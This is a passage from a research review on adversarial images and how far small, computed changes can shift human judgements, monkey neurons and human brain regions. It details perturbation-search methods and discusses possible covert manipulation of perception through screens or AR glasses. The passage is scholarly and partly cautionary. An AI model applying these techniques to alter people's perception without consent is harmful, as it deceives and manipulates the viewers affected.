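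Zhou and Firestone had expected some failures of this kind. They doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous altered panda image, and suggested that the limits of human eyesight might be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues reply that machines also fail when an attacker changes an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. However, people who guess no better than chance may still perceive more than their answers show. Lepori and Firestone (2022) point out in *Can You Hear Me Now?* that people cannot explicitly report much of what they perceive, so direct questions can lead researchers to misjudge how much human and machine perception overlap.

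### Predicting an error and making it

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that anticipating a network's answer to an adversarial pattern is very different from being susceptible to the pattern. They therefore object to treating Zhou and Firestone's results as evidence of human susceptibility. Similarly, a teacher can predict, without making the mistake herself, that many pupils will add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5.

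The distinction is clearest in Zhou and Firestone's last three experiments. In Experiment 5, participants saw an altered digit and had to name a digit other than the original, so the task ruled out their normal answer. In Experiment 6, the noisy patch sometimes resembled a tiny version of the target object. Someone could see a subway train, notice something like a milk can in the corner and correctly guess that the machine had answered "milk can", all while perceiving the picture accurately.

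In Experiment 3b, participants chose a label for themselves, and mean agreement was almost the same as when they guessed the machine's label (10.0 against 10.1 percent). This seems to answer the objection. The results may be similar because people do not really switch to thinking like a machine when asked. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, report from earlier work that people tend to assume an AI makes decisions as they do. But participants in Experiment 3b still had to pick from a list that contained the machine's answer, and Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people would have recognised most of the images without some idea of the options.

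They also argue that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that people can express this difference. An image classifier can't, because it has to give the best label it has. Its label "bagel" may therefore mean no more than the same label chosen by a participant. This is a good reason not to read too much into a classifier's confident label, but it doesn't explain why people usually favoured a different label from the machine's when they had to choose from the same 48.

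### Why a visual illusion is not an adversarial example

Visual illusions show that people misperceive things, but Wichmann and Geirhos say they do not settle whether people are susceptible to adversarial-style stimuli. An attacker can fool a network starting from almost any photograph, whereas known illusions require a particular arrangement. The Kanizsa triangle, for instance, depends on notched discs placed so that people see the edges of a triangle nobody drew. No one knows how to turn an arbitrary photograph of bananas into such an illusion by adjusting each pixel slightly.

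They exclude ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, for the same reason. They also exclude photographs that are merely hard to recognise, which some researchers call natural adversarial examples. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) reports five experiments on whether people can predict machines' mistakes on such photographs, so it too is about anticipation.

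Wichmann and Geirhos propose the "crocodile conjecture", that no change of at most 1 percent of the brightness range per pixel will make people classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. Changes within that limit can fool ResNet-50, a standard network. They reason that people recognise objects largely by shape, which such small changes cannot alter much. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show people the altered picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and have them choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Wichmann and Geirhos do not specify how many people would have to choose "crocodile".

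They admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. The usual search for adversarial examples needs gradients and repeatable answers, and people provide neither. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives some idea of how much this matters. Participants chose between two labels, such as lion and race car, for generated pictures that one robustified network would give the first label and another the second. People agreed with each of the four networks on 49 to 51 percent of the pictures made to target it, while the majority answer among other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time.

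The average of about 50 percent was inevitable, since anyone who agreed with one network on a picture disagreed with the other. No network matched people's choices clearly more often than the rest, which is the informative result. On pictures made to target other networks, the same four matched people's choices 65 to 72 percent of the time. Networks therefore disagree with people most on pictures optimised against them. Nobody in these experiments optimised a picture against a person, so people's resistance to images designed for machines is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it first appears.

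### A test for human susceptibility

The dispute suggests four conditions that an experiment should meet before anyone counts it as evidence that adversarial perturbations influence people:

1. The effect arises from arbitrary images, which the researchers have not selected because people already see the target class in them.
2. People's answers move toward the target class, and not just away from the correct one.
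3. The effect is larger than that of a matched control, such as the same perturbation flipped.
4. Educated guessing cannot explain the effect. Participants report what they see, and the options do not give the target away.

An effect can meet all four conditions and still fall far short of what the crocodile conjecture rules out.

All eight of Zhou and Firestone's experiments meet the second condition. The fooling images fail the first because they are not altered versions of ordinary pictures, but the digits, photographs and 3D objects largely meet it. No experiment meets the third, because participants never saw the same noise moved or flipped, though the random alternative labels do guard against a general preference for certain words. No experiment meets the fourth either, because even in 3b people could use the list of labels to narrow down their guesses.

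Dujmović and colleagues also used fooling images throughout, so their experiments do not meet the first condition. When the alternative labels were random, agreement went in the predicted direction, but not consistently across types of image. When they used competing labels to control for educated guessing, agreement mostly disappeared. They did not include a flipped or displaced version of each pattern, so their experiments do not meet the third condition either. In the study of robustified networks, people gave their own judgements, but the pictures came from a generator and there was no matched perturbation control. The study found no reliable shift in people's judgements toward the label each targeted network favoured.

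Elsayed and colleagues come closer, with photographs, a flipped control, and a test in which both answers were wrong. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the perturbations are more than arbitrary noise to people, but object that the brief exposures made errors common even on clean pictures and that the paired categories were closely related. The later paired-image experiments meet the first three conditions, though their instructions leave some doubt about the fourth. Their smallest perturbation, with an epsilon of 2, falls within the crocodile conjecture's limit of about 2.5 brightness levels, but its effect was tiny. Gaziv and colleagues shifted people's answers much further toward chosen categories, starting from arbitrary photographs, but used changes with an L2 norm up to nearly eight times what that limit allows.

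## How far can a small change to an image move what a person sees?

Perturbations computed on standard networks move people's choices by a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues obtained far larger shifts with perturbations computed on robustified networks. With their best guide model, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers picked a new category in advance, people named it about 60 percent of the time. The implications for human vision depend on how small the changes were and whether the altered pictures still showed the original animal.

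### A different kind of guide model

The four guide models were all ResNet50s that differed only in their training. One had ordinary training. The other three were trained on images with perturbations of L2 length up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively, measured on images 224 pixels square with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The photographs came from a part of ImageNet that merges many narrow labels into nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. From each photograph, the researchers made one picture meant to push the guide away from the correct category, whatever it answered instead, and eight more meant to push it toward each of the other categories. They did this at many perturbation sizes. At each step of the search, they updated the perturbation *d* by

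d ← Proj(d + ηg)

where *g* is the gradient of the guide's loss with respect to the pixels, *η* is the step size, and Proj shrinks *d* back to length ε whenever it has grown longer. To reach a target class, they stepped in the opposite direction, down the loss for that class, which makes the guide more confident in it. The search took 200 to 2,000 steps, and one graphics processor finished 100 pictures within five minutes. It used no data from people.

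Gaziv and colleagues then recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In each trial, a picture appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, with no mask before or after it. A blank grey screen followed, and then a ring of nine labelled buttons, randomly reordered each time. Participants picked the label that best described the picture, with no time limit. A session had 100 main trials, mixed with some unaltered photographs and with ten pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person should always get right.

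The researchers used the blue shapes to correct for inattention. If someone presses one of the nine buttons at random on a share γ of trials and otherwise gives a certain answer with probability *p*, they give that answer at a rate of p(1 − γ) + γ/9. The researchers estimated γ from errors on the blue shapes and solved for *p*. The correction is small, because γ averaged 4.9 percent and was zero for the median participant. At the average γ, a corrected figure of 60 percent corresponds to a raw figure of 57.6 percent.

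The guide trained at length 3 had the strongest effects, and it produced the figures of 90 and 60 percent at a perturbation size of 30. Perturbations of the same size from the standard guide had almost no effect on the category people named. The guide trained at length 1 also had much weaker effects. The guide trained at length 10 reliably moved people toward the target but disrupted their answers less than the length 3 guide did at the same perturbation size, so more robustification is not always better. As another control, the researchers blended each photograph with a random photograph from the target class and limited the change to the same size, but this did not make people name the target more often.

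The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than the 60 percent figure. If a perturbation only made the animal unrecognisable and people pressed one of the nine buttons at random, 89 percent of their answers would still miss the original category. That would not explain the 60 percent figure, because making a picture unrecognisable does not favour the category the researchers chose. Comparing the 60 percent with the 11 percent expected from random guessing understates the effect, because people misnamed unaltered photographs only 11.6 percent of the time. If those errors were spread evenly across the eight wrong answers, each target would have drawn about 1.5 percent of answers without any perturbation.

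The method also worked on pictures unlike those in the guide's training set. At the same perturbation size, people named the target 55 percent of the time when the search started from an arbitrary picture from the internet or social media. The rate was 70 percent when it started from random noise, though for some categories the noise often failed to turn into a convincing picture. The researchers also steered pictures toward nine new categories, such as koala, octopus and zebra, by moving the guide's internal features toward their average over 60 example photographs. This worked less well on average, but it showed that the method isn't limited to the original nine labels.

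Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby pictures "wormholes", short routes from one perceived category to a very different one. They do not claim that every photograph has a wormhole to every category, but they treat their figures as lower bounds because a guide that matched human vision better should find more effective changes. Disrupting human perception currently takes perturbations about twice as large as those that equally disrupt a second network of the guide's type. Better guides may narrow that gap, or people may be harder to influence.

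### How small is a perturbation of length 30?

A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1, so the greatest distance between two pictures, from all black to all white, is √150,528, or about 388. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each value by 30/388, or 0.077, which is about 20 of the 255 brightness levels. The table compares this with the changes in the earlier paired-image experiments, where epsilon limited the change to each value separately. The lengths in those rows are the maximum that epsilon allows in a picture 256 pixels square.

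| Change | L2 length | Root-mean-square change per value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 2, the smallest in the paired-image experiments | at most 3.5 | at most 2 |
| Size used to train the best guide | 3 | 2 |
| Size at which people named the best guide's target more than 10% of the time | 9 | 6 |
| Epsilon 16, the largest in the paired-image experiments | at most 27.8 | at most 16 |
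| Size at which people named the best guide's target about 60% of the time | 30 | 20 |
| Median distance between two natural photographs | 132 | 87 |

Per pixel value, epsilon 16 allows about four-fifths as much change as a length of 30. But in the paired-image experiments, people who saw images changed at epsilon 16 still usually named the object correctly, and their forced choices were only several percentage points above chance. The difference in size is far too small to explain the difference in effect. The guide model is the likely cause, and Gaziv and colleagues' comparison supports this because they set the same limit on perturbation size for their standard and robustified guides.

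The direction of the change matters as much for people as for networks. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the paper, reports that random noise with a length of 30 raised people's error rate from 11.6 to 13.4 percent, which is within the margin of error. The researchers chose 30 as the upper end of their "low-norm" range because people's answers hold steady under random changes of that size.

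But an L2 limit allows the change to be concentrated in one place, which never happens with random noise. A change of length 30 could shift a tenth of the values by 62 levels each, or turn a black square of 17 by 17 pixels completely white. Such a square covers only 0.6 percent of the picture, but in the right spot it could make an eye or a nose. Concentration is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers also limited each value separately and judged by eye that the results were comparable.

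Perturbations of this size are probably visible. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of networks that predict brain responses, used pilot data to confirm that people could not detect noise at an epsilon of 5. That noise is at most about a quarter of the size of the change at length 30, whether epsilon means an L2 length or brightness levels. The perturbations are small compared with the difference between two photographs, but there is no evidence that they are imperceptible. Gaziv and colleagues asked participants only what the picture showed, not whether it looked altered.

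### Are people wrong about the altered picture?

If most people answer "dog" when they see a perturbed photograph of a frog, the perturbation may have fooled them, or it may have turned the picture into one of a dog, in which case they are right. Both cases are mistakes under Elsayed and colleagues' definition, because the correct answer is taken to be the label of the unaltered image. This definition works only if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, which is doubtful for a perturbation of length 30.

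Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, point out that under a large perturbation, people and the attacked network may agree about the content. The picture is then a valid example of the new class, and the attack has failed. They also cite work in which a person changed the true class of pictures by hand while staying within a limit on the perturbation's norm. Similarly, two short pen strokes will turn a 3 into an 8, and a reader who then says "8" is correct.

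This happens in ordinary tests of robustness too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) attacked 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, and its best network misclassified 2,629 of the altered images. The study showed these to people and to GPT-4, and concluded from their answers that 727 (28 percent) were not valid tests. The attack had added an object from the wrong category to some of them and made the original object impossible to see in others. The study's totals imply that people named about 64 percent of the 2,629 correctly, well below their accuracy on the clean versions.

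The supplement reports that disruption stayed largely the same when the researchers varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, using perturbations of length 20. If people named the wrong animal because they had too little time, a longer look should have helped, so this result favours the view that the picture itself has changed. But 800 milliseconds is still a short look, and the researchers did not run the same test on the pictures with a chosen target.

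The answer buttons did not include "none of these" or "something between a frog and a dog", so someone who saw a frog with furry patches and a muzzle had to choose one animal. A 60 percent rate therefore does not mean that 60 percent of viewers saw an ordinary dog. Researchers could find out what people saw by letting them look as long as they like, then asking them to describe the picture in their own words and say whether it could pass for a normal photograph of the animal they named.

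Until someone does this, the strongest effects seem better described as editing than as deception. On that view, the discovery is that such an edit can be very small and that a computer can find it without human help. Gaziv and colleagues warn that malicious actors might use such methods to disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent. But at the sizes that work best, the danger resembles that of a retouched photograph, where the viewer may be wrong only in assuming that a camera recorded what the picture shows.

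### Pictures that divide people

Gaziv and colleagues averaged over participants, but the same picture can look different to different people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Chen Wei and colleagues tried to make digits that one person would read as a 3, say, and another as a 7.

The researchers used a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise step by step, and adjusted each step using the outputs of image classifiers. In one version, they steered the picture until a single classifier gave two digits equal probability. In the other, they steered it until one classifier gave "3" a high probability and a second gave "7" a high probability. The results still looked like digits because the diffusion model had been trained on real handwriting. There is no perturbation size to report because the method didn't start from an existing picture.

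For close to 80 percent of the pictures, people's answers fell mostly on one or both of the intended digits. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as a success if the two digits together received at least 80 percent of the answers and each received at least 10 percent. This rule is generous because each picture had only about six viewers, so a single answer for a digit was enough to reach 10 percent. The success rate exceeded 35 percent for pairs that look alike, such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, but was below 3 percent for 2 and 9 or 7 and 8.

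The researchers next trained the classifiers further on everyone's answers, which improved the classifiers' predictions by about 20 percentage points. Adding one person's own answers improved predictions for that person by about 5 more points, and the personal version was more accurate for 241 of the 246 participants. This shows that people differ in stable ways that a network can learn, at least for ambiguous digits.

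To test whether such a network could also steer people, the team brought 18 new participants into the laboratory. Each person judged 500 digits, and the researchers fitted a network to that person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they then generated about 180 pictures intended to make the two people give different digits. Compared with the first set of pictures, the pair gave the two intended digits, one each, about 3 percentage points more often. When they did, each person gave the digit meant for them about 12 points more often.

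Knowing the individuals therefore helped the researchers predict who would give which answer, but hardly increased how often a pair disagreed. In a smaller check with photographs of animals, personal training similarly improved prediction, adding about 2 points of accuracy, but the researchers did not try to steer people with those photographs. This is early evidence that a system could tailor pictures to one person's perception, but only if the pictures were already ambiguous and the system had hundreds of answers from that person.

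### Pictures that divide models

The pictures on which two classifiers give different answers are an example of what Golan and colleagues call controversial stimuli. To find one, they start from random noise and adjust it to raise a score. In its simplest form, for models A and B and the digits 3 and 7, the score is

score(x) = min{ P_A(3 | x), P_B(7 | x) }

Because the score is the smaller of the two probabilities, it is high only when both models are confident. If model A classifies a picture as a 3 and model B classifies it as a 7, a person can agree with at most one of them. Every controversial picture therefore counts against at least one model, and researchers don't have to assume what the picture really shows.

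Golan and colleagues compared nine models that classify handwritten digits, using ratings from 30 people, and seven that classify small photographs, using ratings from 60. Participants rated how likely each category was to be present, and could rate several highly or none. When two standard networks disagreed, the picture usually looked like nothing to people. When one of the two digit models had been robustified with an L2 limit, traces of a real digit often appeared, and people's ratings tended to agree with that network. This fits the finding that image changes guided by a robustified network shift what people see, while changes guided by a standard network do not.

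Robustified networks predicted people's ratings of digits less well than a model that learns what each class looks like and compares the picture with that. For photographs, the best predictor was a hybrid model that learns both to label pictures and to estimate how plausible they are, though it had no clear advantage on the controversial pictures alone. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

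*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Itay Reznik, Golan and two colleagues, applies the idea to four larger networks, all trained to withstand changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel value. An evolutionary algorithm searched the inputs of a picture generator for images that one network confidently put in one category and a second network in another. The generator had learned from photographs, so its pictures contained object-like forms, though some were hard to identify.

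Each of the four networks matched people on about half of the pictures aimed at it. The average had to be 50 percent, because nobody can agree with both networks in a pair, but an individual network could have scored higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one network's category preferences, that network matched them on 85.5 to 87.9 percent of its pictures. A network with preferences close to people's would therefore have scored well above 50 percent, and none of the four did.

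Seventeen other robustified networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure of how well such networks match people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Measured from a baseline of 50 percent, the networks got a little over halfway to the level of agreement between people. The pictures still put these networks at a disadvantage because they were made by searching for images on which similar networks disagree, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary photographs. Among the 17, the more robust networks did not agree with people noticeably more than the less robust ones.

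These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to natural photographs. For the four networks in the newer study, the limit of 4 levels per value corresponds to an L2 length of at most 6.1, and the generated pictures could lie at any distance from a photograph. Gaziv and colleagues also went well beyond the training range, with changes of length 30, ten times the size used to train their best guide. But they started from photographs and sought a strong response for one category, whereas the newer study searched for disagreement. A network can be good enough to guide changes that make people see a frog as a dog and still misplace many category boundaries.

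The four networks matched people least on the pictures aimed at those networks, which suggests that pushing a guide network's response as high as possible produces pictures that reflect that network's quirks. Someone designing stimuli this way could try to filter out the quirks by checking each picture against networks not used in the search, but the study did not test whether this strengthens the effect on people.

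Reznik and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system might have its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is so hard to optimise a picture against one individual. Wei and colleagues attempted this indirectly by fitting a network to each person, but with 500 answers per person the effects were only modest.

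## Can images be designed to drive chosen neurons and brain regions?

Researchers can design images that make chosen neurons in a monkey fire more strongly than ordinary photographs do, and images that raise activity in chosen regions of the human brain. To do this, they fit a model to brain recordings, which hold far more information than a person's choice between a few labels. The monkey results are strong but cover about ten recording sites at a time. The human results are coarser, and in a test on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, designed images did no better than well-chosen photographs.

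### The closed loop

Most of these experiments run as a closed loop, in which the responses from one session decide which images come next.

1. Researchers record how neurons or brain regions respond to hundreds or thousands of natural images.
2. They fit an encoding model to the recordings. Usually they take a network already trained to recognise objects and learn only a last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a predicted response.
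3. They search for images that should produce the response they want, either building them up from random noise or altering photographs.
4. They show the new images, usually to the same animal and mixed with unaltered ones, and compare the measured responses with the predicted ones.

In its simplest form, the model fitted in step 2 is

r(x) = w · φ(x) + b

where φ(x) is the list of feature values that the network computes for image *x*, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are the numbers that best reproduce the recordings. Step 3 is then the gradient search an attacker runs on a classifier, with a firing rate in place of the probability of a target class. Step 4 is the real test, because a search of this kind will nearly always raise the prediction, whether or not the neuron follows.

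Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, improved their model of one visual area by repeatedly alternating between recording and training. It is also possible to search for effective images without an encoding model. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to turn lists of numbers into images, recorded a neuron's response to each image, and used a genetic algorithm to recombine the lists whose images drew the most spikes. A faulty model of the neuron can't mislead this kind of search, but Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, point out that it needs a great many repeated measurements.

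### Cells driven beyond their natural range

In monkeys and people, signals about what an object is pass from the first visual area, V1, through areas such as V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage devoted mainly to vision. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used synthetic images to raise activity at chosen recording sites in macaque V4 above the level that natural images produced. They also tried to raise activity at some sites without changing it at others. They reported more independent control than anyone had achieved before, but called the method imperfect.

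Ponce and colleagues reached a similar result in IT by using neurons' responses to guide a generative model as it evolved images. These images activated the cells more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. Some resembled animals or faces familiar to the monkey, and others matched no obvious category. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, have since used the responses of neurons in V1, V4 and posterior IT to guide a generative model in the same way. In all this work, "beyond the natural range" means beyond the natural images the researchers showed, so a photograph they didn't try might have done as well.

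Nothing limited how strange these images could look. *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (Li Yuan and colleagues, 2020) altered existing pictures instead. The researchers fitted a model to face-selective cells in macaque IT and used it to change pictures, such as human faces, until the predicted responses resembled those to another category, such as monkey faces. The cells responded to the altered pictures much as they did to the target category, and both monkeys and people tended to misclassify the pictures. This is one of the few studies to measure a perturbation's effects on both neurons and behaviour, but, as in the "wormhole" experiments, the altered pictures may simply have come to look like the new category.

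*Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that tiny pixel changes could substantially alter the response of a chosen site in IT. Single neurons in the monkey brain are therefore less steady than the stability of human object recognition might suggest.

### Steering ten sites at once

Raising one neuron's activity is of little use if its neighbours' activity rises too. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to shift a small population of IT sites in a pattern they chose, while otherwise disturbing the population as little as possible. They used a robustified ResNet-50 to guide the image changes, as in the earlier "wormhole" experiments with people, which Gaziv and DiCarlo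 also worked on.

The researchers ran six experiments in three macaques, typically with about ten sites each. A site is an electrode contact that picks up signals from several nearby neurons. On the first day, the monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each, for a tenth of a second each time. At the published pace, this takes nearly two hours even if the monkey never looks away. Overnight, the researchers fitted the encoding model and computed perturbations for new photographs. The next day, they showed each of these photographs and its altered versions in random order, typically 40 times apiece.

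To describe the result, let Δ be the list of changes in the sites' activity when the altered picture replaces the original, and let *u* be the chosen direction, a list of length 1 that gives the intended pattern of change. Gaziv and colleagues split Δ into two parts:

intended shift = Δ · u

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of sites. They measured both in units of σ, the standard deviation of normal responses to about 50 natural images, after a transformation that removes correlations between sites. A range of 4σ covers about 95 percent of normal responses. The search maximised the predicted intended shift and heavily penalised any predicted side effect above a limit of 0.1 to 0.5σ.

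The simplest goal was to raise activity at one of the seven sites without changing it at the other six. The table shows the results for three target sites and 50 photographs.

| Target site | Responses to the original photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to the altered versions | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

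At site 1, the average altered picture drew 75 percent more spikes than the most effective of the 50 originals. At site 2, it drew 13 percent more. At site 3, it drew slightly fewer, although most altered pictures drew far more spikes than their own originals. Responses at the other sites typically changed little.

Four further experiments each used ten directions that involved several sites at once. The typical intended shift was 2.7σ, 153 percent larger than the side effect of about 1.1σ. The side effects differed in direction from picture to picture, so averaging the activity over pictures before measuring the side effect reduced it to about 0.55σ. A brain area that sums its input over a second or two might therefore receive a cleaner signal than any single picture produces.

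Two details make these figures less impressive than they look. First, the formula for the side effect divides by √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten sites, to make populations of different sizes comparable. Without this division, the population moved about 3.2σ off the intended direction for every 2.7σ along it. Second, in three of the four experiments, the researchers used the encoding model to rank 637 candidate directions by how far each would let the population move, then took the eight best and the two worst. The average therefore mostly describes directions that were predicted to be easy.

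The model ranked the directions fairly well but overstated how far, and how precisely, the population would move. Across photographs, it had typically predicted shifts of 2.5 to 8σ. Gaziv and colleagues offer three explanations, which may all be partly true: each monkey's visual system has quirks that no general model captures, the network is wrong about visual systems in general, or the fit between network and recording sites is inaccurate. They explored the third by replacing the monkey with units from the network itself, which made the network correct by construction. Precision still fell to a fifth of what the fitted model predicted, even with as many training pictures as there are in ImageNet. Longer recordings alone may therefore not fix the problem.

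The last experiment imitated natural viewing, in which people and monkeys look around a scene in jumps. The researchers photographed 12 scenes with a smartphone and cut eight pieces from each to represent successive points of gaze. They showed each piece for 180 milliseconds, with 20 milliseconds between pieces. The target was the logo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided into 11 columns, each a pattern of activity over six sites. The logo was recognisable when the measured changes were placed side by side. The typical shift was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ under ordinary laboratory timing. However, the monkey kept its gaze on a dot throughout, and the researchers had prepared every piece in advance.

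### No single overlay for every picture

Each of these perturbations was made for a single photograph. A fixed perturbation that worked on any picture would be far easier to use, since someone could build it into a screen or a pair of spectacles. Gaziv and colleagues used the encoding model to search for one but did not find it. They computed perturbations for 50 photographs at once and penalised differences between the perturbations. As they strengthened the penalty, the predicted shift shrank to nothing.

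They attribute this to the highly non-linear path from pixels to IT activity, which means that a change that raises a neuron's response to one picture may lower its response to another or do nothing. They also simulated seven standard Adobe Photoshop enhancement effects, many of which adapt to the picture. These produced much weaker shifts than the tailored perturbations and generally had larger side effects.

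This evidence comes from a model fitted in a single experiment, and nobody showed a monkey a fixed perturbation. The search also required precise effects and capped side effects, so some overlay could still disturb IT activity in an uncontrolled way. However, the model overestimated how well tailored perturbations would work, which makes it less likely that it missed a powerful general one.

If the prediction holds, steering IT activity continuously would require computing a new perturbation for each view. The published search typically took 5,000 steps per picture, while the eye moves to a new point about five times a second. Gaziv and colleagues suggest delivering the perturbations through fast augmented-reality glasses or altered screen content. With a screen, the designer knows the picture in advance but not where the viewer will look.

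### Accurate predictors can be poor guides

An encoding model can predict neural responses to photographs very well and still be a bad guide for changing those responses. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted a standard ResNet-50 and a robustified one to the responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

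The researchers then altered each of ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from versions meant to lower a site's activity to versions meant to raise it. If the model is right about what the site responds to, measured activity should rise with the target. At the five most reliable sites in the first monkey, the correlation between target and measured activity averaged 0.855 for images made with the robustified network and 0.470 for those made with the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. These correlations measure how closely activity followed the target, but not how much it changed.

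Images guided by the robustified model emphasised the contours of whole faces, while those guided by the standard model relied more on local textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted high activity and the other predicted suppression. Only the robustified model predicted the direction of the response correctly.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a wider comparison with five macaques, three visual areas and encoding models built on ten networks. Nearly all the networks were similarly accurate on new photographs, but the adversarially trained ones were consistently better at controlling neurons, with correlations above 0.8 at certain sites. Wang worked on both studies, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites a longer 2026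 paper by Prince and colleagues as evidence of the same advantage.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, attribute the failure of accuracy to carry over from prediction to control to features that hardly vary in natural images, especially fine detail. In an invented example, a neuron's response equals a coarse feature *a* and does not depend on a fine feature *b*. Across photographs, *a* has a standard deviation of 1, while *b* varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Because *b* varies so little, the recordings barely constrain its weight, and the regression might produce *a* + 2*b*. On photographs, this wrong formula still correlates with the true response at 0.995.

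If someone uses the wrong formula to design a change of total length 1, they will put 0.45 into *a* and 0.89 into *b*, because the formula gives *b* twice the weight of *a*. The formula predicts a rise of 2.24, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.45. With the correct formula, they would have put the whole change into *a* and raised the response by 1. The wrong formula would also have predicted that rise correctly. This fits another finding from Wang and colleagues, that some models that cannot produce images that drive neurons can still predict which images from other models will work.

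Models of the human brain have the same weakness. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, an imperceptible change to a photograph sharply shifted the response that a model built on a standard network predicted for face, place and body regions. A large predicted effect on a brain region is therefore weak evidence of a real effect until someone measures the region's response.

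### Images for human brain regions

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in healthy people's brains, so most human work relies on fMRI. Each fMRI measurement comes from a voxel, a block of tissue about two millimetres across that contains a huge number of neurons. fMRI therefore can't match the precision of the monkey experiments, but it can cover the whole brain.

Shinkle and Lescroart fitted an encoding model to fMRI recordings of people watching natural film clips. The model predicted brain activity from about 78,000 features taken from all levels of Inception V3, an image-recognition network. They then started with random noise and altered it over 2,500 steps to produce images that raised the predicted activity of five regions: the early visual area V3 and the regions that respond to objects, faces, bodies and scenes. The images for the face region contained recognisable parts of faces,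 and those for the scene region looked like scenes.

Two people viewed the images in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to images made for that region than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant for the face, body and scene regions in one person, and only for the face region in the other. The researchers then made images from the averaged predictions for four people and showed these images to four new people. Across the new participants, the V3, face and body regions responded significantly more to the images made for them. The scene region also responded more to its images, but not significantly.

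Shinkle and Lescroart compared synthetic images only with one another, so their results show that the images were selective but not that they worked better than photographs. A conference abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* supports a somewhat stronger claim about BrainDiVE, a method that steers a diffusion model with the gradients of an encoding model. In 12 new participants, BrainDiVE's images made the target regions significantly more selective for their preferred category than natural images did. The researchers could also drive two neighbouring face regions differentially. But selectivity can rise when a region responds less to everything else, so greater selectivity doesn't necessarily mean a greater response.

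Researchers have explored video and text less than images. *NEvo* (2026) introduces a way to generate video for chosen brain regions, and it found no earlier work that had used an encoding model to synthesise moving stimuli for this purpose. For text, Prince and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Tuckute and colleagues on using large language models to drive and suppress the human language network.

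### A test on the amygdala

All these targets lie in areas whose function is to process the stimulus. The amygdala is more relevant to concerns about manipulation because it is central to emotion and to conditions such as anxiety. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) designed images to raise or lower amygdala activity and tested them on people whose data had not been used to build the model.

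The researchers began with fMRI data from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They fitted an encoding model to each person's data and averaged the predictions. From a pool of 72,000 photographs, they took the 65 with the highest predicted amygdala response, the 65 with the lowest and the 65 closest to zero. They used this last group as starting points for designed images. To design an image, a search adjusted 12,288 numbers that describe a picture's content in a vision-language model, rather than adjusting pixels directly, and a diffusion model drew the result. A second encoding model, which was not used in the search, helped select the final images.

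Six new participants each saw all 325 images twice in the scanner. The researchers excluded data from a seventh, who had moved too much.

| Image set | How Chen and colleagues obtained it | Measured amygdala response compared with neutral photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural high | Highest predictions among 72,000 photographs | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Designed high | Neutral photographs optimised upward | Higher (p < 0.001) |
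| Designed low | Neutral photographs optimised downward | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.088) |
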